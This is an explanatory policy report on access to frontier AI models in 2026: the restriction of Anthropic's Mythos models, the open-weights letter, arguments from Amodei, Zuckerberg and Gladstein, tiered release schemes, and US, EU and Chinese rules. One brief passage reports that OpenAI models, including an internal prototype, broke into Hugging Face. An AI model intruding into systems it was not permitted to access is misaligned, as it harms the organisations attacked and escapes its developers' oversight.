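Excluded organisations had an alternative. According to Payment Expert (2026), OpenAI offered its support to the European Union. *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (Axios, 2026) reported that by May, outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for vetted defenders, was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits.

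The June order cut off people who had no part in the dispute. Ordinary customers lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks, and approved American defenders lost Mythos 5 for two. Foreign partners in Glasswing waited longer because the government at first approved only American organisations. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power over the models a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to develop its own models.

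### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to the public in April. The closest comparison is GPT-5.5, which the public could buy, and no cyber catastrophe followed its release. But GPT-5.5 was worse than Mythos at exploiting security flaws and had its own safeguards. One would expect no disaster if the restriction on Mythos worked, and also if the danger was smaller than Anthropic feared.

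The evidence of benefit has the same weakness, because Mozilla and the other partners gained a better model, free credits and a reason to hurry all at once. Researchers could learn more by comparing organisations that joined Glasswing in April with similar ones that joined in June. Any extra fixes the early group made in those two months would be better evidence of the effect of access itself. However, Anthropic chose its partners for their importance, so the two groups would differ in other ways.

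### Did the public still get the best AI?

For two months from April, the public couldn't buy Anthropic's best model at any price. Access depended on whether an organisation maintained important software, so Karpathy's observation that a billionaire used the same model as everyone else no longer described AI well.

Fable 5 restored much of the equality between users for everyday work. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research, close to Mythos 5.2's 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The two versions cost the same, so access to Mythos 5.2 depends on approval rather than wealth. A gap remains in hacking and some areas of biology, where the filters apply.

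Approved users don't necessarily get the best model either. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July was an internal prototype more capable than GPT-5.6, which the company was then selling.

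## Published arguments and rules on who should have access

In July 2026 some American officials were reportedly considering a ban on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic opposed banning open weights. They disagreed about whether a developer should have to test a powerful model for dangerous abilities before publishing it, and about whether giving everyone the same model helps defenders more than attackers.

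### The July letter

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared an open letter against restrictions on 24 July. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face, but not OpenAI or Google. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), both signed over the following weekend, so accounts of who signed differ. The later copy on Microsoft's website, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists both among more than 270 signatories by 3 August, but Anthropic never signed.

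OpenAI's signature was a surprise because, two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as allied against researchers and startups who wanted broad access.

The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without paying top prices, and keep their data and improvements to themselves. They accept that changes to a published model are hard to trace or reverse, but reply that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that many outside researchers will find more faults than one company's staff. They want protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms".

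Revolut's savings support the economic case, and Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its breach is a good example of a defender that needed a model on its own machines. The comparison with open-source software is weaker. Web browser users want the repair when volunteers fix a flaw, but a criminal has no reason to install a safer version of a model, so finding a fault in its safeguards doesn't lead to a remedy in the same way.

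### Amodei's case for testing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a company post. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. Legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be criminals, so banning them from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition without stopping an attack.

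His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. Whether it publishes the weights is irrelevant to that danger, and the worst model might be one that it trains in secret. His second fear is misuse, where he thinks open weights may carry more risk because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. He proposes three measures:

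- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China
- acting against distillation on an industrial scale
- requiring safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed

Amodei disputes the claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He fears that in biology a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deliver. The signatories' rule of waiting for demonstrated harm works tolerably for a flaw that a company can repair within a week, but badly if the first demonstrated harm is a pandemic.

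Applying the same tests to open-weight and closed models could still restrict open-weight models more. If tests showed that one model of each kind would help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus, the closed model's developer could add filters and sell it, while the open-weight model's developer might have no safe way to publish. That difference may be justified, but for the strongest models it could amount to the ban that Amodei rejects. He does not rule out that new training methods will make open weights safer.

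David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has objected that such rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Amodei would exempt less capable models, and he told an interviewer he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models", according to Fortune (2026). The exemption would protect a university or a small startup, but not a well-funded open developer that catches up with Anthropic.

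*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that restricting one provider may only determine who can use an ability easily, without controlling the ability itself. The restriction on Mythos Preview worked only until Z.ai published a model with some of the same skills. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work and that China would have to agree to it.

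### Zuckerberg's balance of power

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August, Mark Zuckerberg argues for broad access on the grounds that safety comes from a balance of power. He says that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would win unjust cases, but courts would become fairer if everyone had one. Similarly, one person with superhuman hacking skill could break into almost anything, but if everyone had that skill, people would secure their systems. He considers a company that trains a powerful model and keeps it for itself the most dangerous case.

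The lawyer example works because the two sides do the same job and a judge decides between them. An attacker and a hospital do different jobs, since the attacker needs only one way in and the hospital has to repair every serious flaw. The backlog of unfixed flaws from Project Glasswing is evidence that being good at finding flaws doesn't quickly make systems secure.

People with access to the same model can still have unequal power if some can afford more compute. Zuckerberg promises a free version for billions of people and an auction for those who want more compute. Two litigants could then use the same AI lawyer, but the richer one could have it prepare the case a hundred times. Amodei told Fortune that open models only partly address the concentration of power because running them takes compute.

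Zuckerberg proposes that developers provide the government with engineers and unfinished versions of new models, so that officials can secure critical systems before release. This would give defenders a head start, much like the one Toner recommends, but without a fixed delay for the public. He thinks even a month's delay could make America lose its lead. For biology, he would control physical materials, speed up the approval of treatments and change course if harmful examples emerged, which again means responding only after harm has occurred.

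Platformer, a technology newsletter, objects that Zuckerberg worries about someone monopolising AI rather than about people losing control of it. Zuckerberg would reply that many competing agents can check one another. That works only if the agents don't share the same fault, and agents built on a few companies' models might well share one. He also wants Meta's board to approve the safety criteria for releases. He would then no longer make the decision alone, but the public would still have no part in it.

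### Privacy for dissidents

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, argues for open-weight models on grounds of political freedom in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy. An activist who plans a protest with a hosted chatbot leaves a record on a company's servers, where a government can request it or a spy can steal it. Paying for a hosted model also usually requires a bank card, which many people under authoritarian rule can't get. Running a downloaded open-weight model avoids both problems. Gladstein has helped activists use AI to build tools such as apps for the families of political prisoners.

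The worry about records is realistic. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that in January 2026 an American judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it. That was a copyright case in a democracy, but it shows that a company can lose control over the records it keeps.

Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak for the agents activists need. Laptops due in autumn 2026, with up to 128 gigabytes of memory, can run models of about 120 billion parameters, roughly 4% as many as Kimi K3 has. A local model also offers no protection from police who seize the laptop, and a government that censors the internet can block Hugging Face.

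The most serious objection is that the same privacy protects criminals, because developers who publish weights cannot limit that privacy to dissidents. But a dissident mostly needs help with writing, planning and simple programming, which models much less capable than the leading ones can provide. Much of Gladstein's case would therefore still hold under a rule that withheld only the most dangerous abilities, as long as good general models remained free to download.

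### What each party stands to gain

All the companies in this dispute would profit from at least some of the policies they recommend. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* compares several of their interests.

| Party | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Led the letter | Sells chips, and gains if many companies run their own models |
| Meta | Signed the letter and favours wide release | Earns its money from advertising, and gains if free models undercut its rivals |
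| Microsoft and Amazon | Signed the letter | Sell computing power, and gain if customers run open-weight models on it |
| OpenAI and Google | Signed the letter | Sell access to closed models, and gain if fewer customers choose free ones |
| Anthropic | Opposes a ban but wants mandatory tests | Sells access to closed models, and gains if rules slow its competitors |

OpenAI and Google signed the letter against their most obvious interest, although signing was easy and commits them to nothing. The letter defends distillation as a normal technique and objects only to unlawful uses, while OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. According to The Week's *Meta*, the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee wrote that Meta lacks an all-powerful closed model only because it failed to build a competitive one. These interests are good reasons to check each company's factual claims, but they don't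 show whether a virus is easier to make than to stop.

### Releasing models in tiers

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a middle course in which a model's openness depends on how safe it proves to be.

Public AI safety institutes would set danger thresholds and publish methods for testing models against particular threats, such as a chemical attack or the sabotage of a power grid. Specialists in those fields would help, and security agencies could contribute secret information. A developer would then present evidence that its model stays below the thresholds, and the results would determine who gets what access.

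| What the tests find | Who gets access | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model is below the danger thresholds | Anyone | Download, alter and share it |
| It is above a threshold but has clear scientific value | Researchers whose credentials the developer has checked | Download it and keep it secure |
| Its weights are too risky to hand out, but supervised use is acceptable | A wider group of researchers and programmers | Experiment in a closed environment without copying the weights |
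| No form of open access is safe enough | Nobody outside the developer's own controls | Nothing with the weights |

Medical databases such as UK Biobank already give sensitive data only to approved researchers. Model weights are harder to protect this way because one leak makes the whole model available to everyone, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. Keeping the weights in a closed environment is therefore safer than sending them to researchers, though it limits what researchers can change.

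Özcan and colleagues would like enforceable international standards, but they expect formal ones to take too long. Until then, much depends on whether developers are willing to follow the institutes' advice. Poor tests will also produce poor tiers. Unlike a mistaken refusal, a mistaken approval for open release can't be corrected later.

The greatest difficulty is that a developer in another country can publish a model anyway. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek offered an R1 model for download that scored higher on general benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, so the higher scores don't prove that R1 was as dangerous, but there was no common test that could have settled the question.

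If an American company puts a model in a restricted tier and a foreign rival publishes an equally capable one five months later, the restriction has provided five months to prepare. If the rival already has an equally capable model to publish, the restriction provides almost no time, and American researchers lose the use of their own country's model. Tiers in one country are therefore mainly a way to gain time to prepare, and they work only while that country leads.

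China may also be building tiers of access. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect the government to let companies release basic models freely, but to review the security of leading ones and keep the most sensitive for domestic use. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, cites a Reuters report from early July that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access, with options that included barring public release. Separate national tiers would not create a common standard, because Chinese officials could keep a harmless model at home for its value or approve one that endangers people elsewhere. Agreement seems most likely on biological weapons, since an epidemic would threaten China as well.

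Another compromise aims to increase the supply of American open models. Leading developers want protection from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving this protection to developers that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This would give customers an alternative to Chinese models, but it wouldn't restrict what Chinese companies publish.

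### American, European and Chinese rules

American rules have mostly not restricted published model weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that a January 2025 export rule covered the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights, because the Commerce Department judged that their benefits "currently outweigh the risks". The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. In August 2026, Cheung and Wang still found no American legal tools for regulating published weights.

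Early testing has depended largely on cooperation, as with GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, and a foreign company that refuses can still publish its model. The government's June order against Anthropic's hosted models was compulsory, so the government acted most forcefully on the form of access that developers can already monitor and withdraw.

The European Union's AI Act covers both hosted and downloadable models that companies offer in the EU. Free and open-source general-purpose models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply. Özcan and colleagues note that, because downloaded models are hard to monitor, the code emphasises putting safeguards in place before release and warning the businesses that build on the models.

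China proposed the most detailed rules for weights on 16 October 2026. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a list of exports that China prohibits or licenses. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence to export the weights or private source code of a model that meets any of three conditions:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
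- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or amount of use.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) instead describes the limits as applying to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could threaten national security, the economy or public safety. Depending on the final wording, that condition could exempt a large model trained on ordinary web pages.

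No released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ calculations by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵, which is enough for the EU to presume systemic risk but only a fifth of the Chinese limit. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had at least 2 trillion parameters. A developer could avoid the parameter limit by making a model slightly smaller, though the top-ten condition might still apply.

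The draft's exemption for open source is broad. It doesn't cover technology that is already public, so Kimi K3's published weights would stay legal to share. For new open-source work, the Commerce Ministry promises automatic licences, which let a company export once it has registered, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* in the state-run Global Times. The rule would then work more like a notification requirement than a veto, but officials would still learn what companies plan to publish and could tighten the procedure later. ChinaTalk also sees an incentive to publish large models before the rule becomes final. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the ministry was still taking comments.

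| Rule | Hosted models | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026, since lifted | Cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models | Did not affect models that others had published |
| EU AI Act | Covers models offered in the EU | Covers them too, with lighter duties below the systemic-risk level |
| China's draft | Leaves apps, websites and APIs alone | Requires a licence for the most advanced, automatic for open-source work, and exempts weights already public |

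China's draft counts transferring a model's weights as an export, while the American order also counted a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export. Under the draft, a foreign customer could keep using a Chinese chatbot, but a foreign cloud company would need permission to run the same model. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the ministry called its controls limited and said most AI technology could still be exported.

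### Where governments can enforce a rule

A government has the most control before a model's weights are published, when it can require a test or a licence from a company within its borders. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can reduce the risk, but only at the right points, because a developer loses control once the weights are public. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether a government could implement a ban on open weights.

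The American government could also act through hosting services, by ordering Hugging Face to delete a model or Amazon to stop running Z.ai's models for its cloud customers. Such orders would hinder use of the largest models, because few people own hardware that can run them. They would do little about models that fit on one graphics card, or about hosts in other countries. Honest users would lose access first, since they are the most likely to rely on well-known services.

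Controls on chips work earlier and more slowly. They can limit the next model a foreign company trains, but they can't remove an existing one. Amodei and Zuckerberg both want to keep them but disagree about distillation, which lets a company do more with fewer chips. Amodei wants governments to crack down on it, while Zuckerberg defends a right to learn from anything one can observe. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access by Chinese companies, which can rent abroad the computing power they can't import, according to CNAS (2026). Chip controls haven't stopped Chinese developers from coming within months of the leading models on most tests, though the gap might have been smaller without them.

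Rules for users work on those who have something to lose by breaking them. A bank will obey a ban on Chinese models because regulators inspect it, but an extortion gang will ignore the ban. Licence terms have the same weakness. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's Llama models even though the licence forbade it. Police can still prosecute an attack, and suppliers of DNA or laboratory equipment can refuse an order, whichever model was used.

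Once people have downloaded a model, a ban can make the model less convenient to use and deter companies from building on it, but it can't recall the copies. Testing a model after publication therefore mostly helps defenders learn what to prepare for.

### Countries that depend on foreign models

For most countries, the immediate risk is that another country's government will cut off their access to capable AI. The June order showed that this could happen. Within days, Z.ai was promoting GLM-5.2 as a model that any company could run on its own hardware, and Rio de Janeiro's city government had published an open model. Sakana, a Japanese developer, advertised its new model as free of the risk of export controls, according to Lawfare, an American site on national security law. These developers must have done most of the work on their models before the order, so the order probably changed their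 marketing more than their research.

Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported that former US officials expected the order to push other countries towards Chinese open-weight models. That would replace one dependence with another. Rio's model, for example, is based on Alibaba's Qwen. A second article in Lawfare compares open weights with the telecommunications equipment that Chinese companies supplied to Ethiopia. The cheap equipment gave Ethiopia a network it needed, but the country took years to regain bargaining power, and did so with the help of another Chinese supplier.

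A country that has downloaded a model can keep running it after the supplier stops cooperating, and can pay anyone to adapt it. It can't do either with a hosted model. But it can still lose access to the next version, and to the chips and cloud services needed to run the current one. Its copy also becomes outdated quickly when the leading models improve every few months.

China's draft makes that loss easier to imagine. In October, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS described the draft in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* as a possible turn away from Beijing's long support for open models. Shivam explains that Indian companies that build on DeepSeek or Qwen could keep their current versions but might face delays or new conditions on later ones. A government can reduce the risk by keeping copies of models from several countries, testing that its public services can switch between them, and securing computing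 power at home. Poor countries most need that computing power and would have the most trouble securing it.
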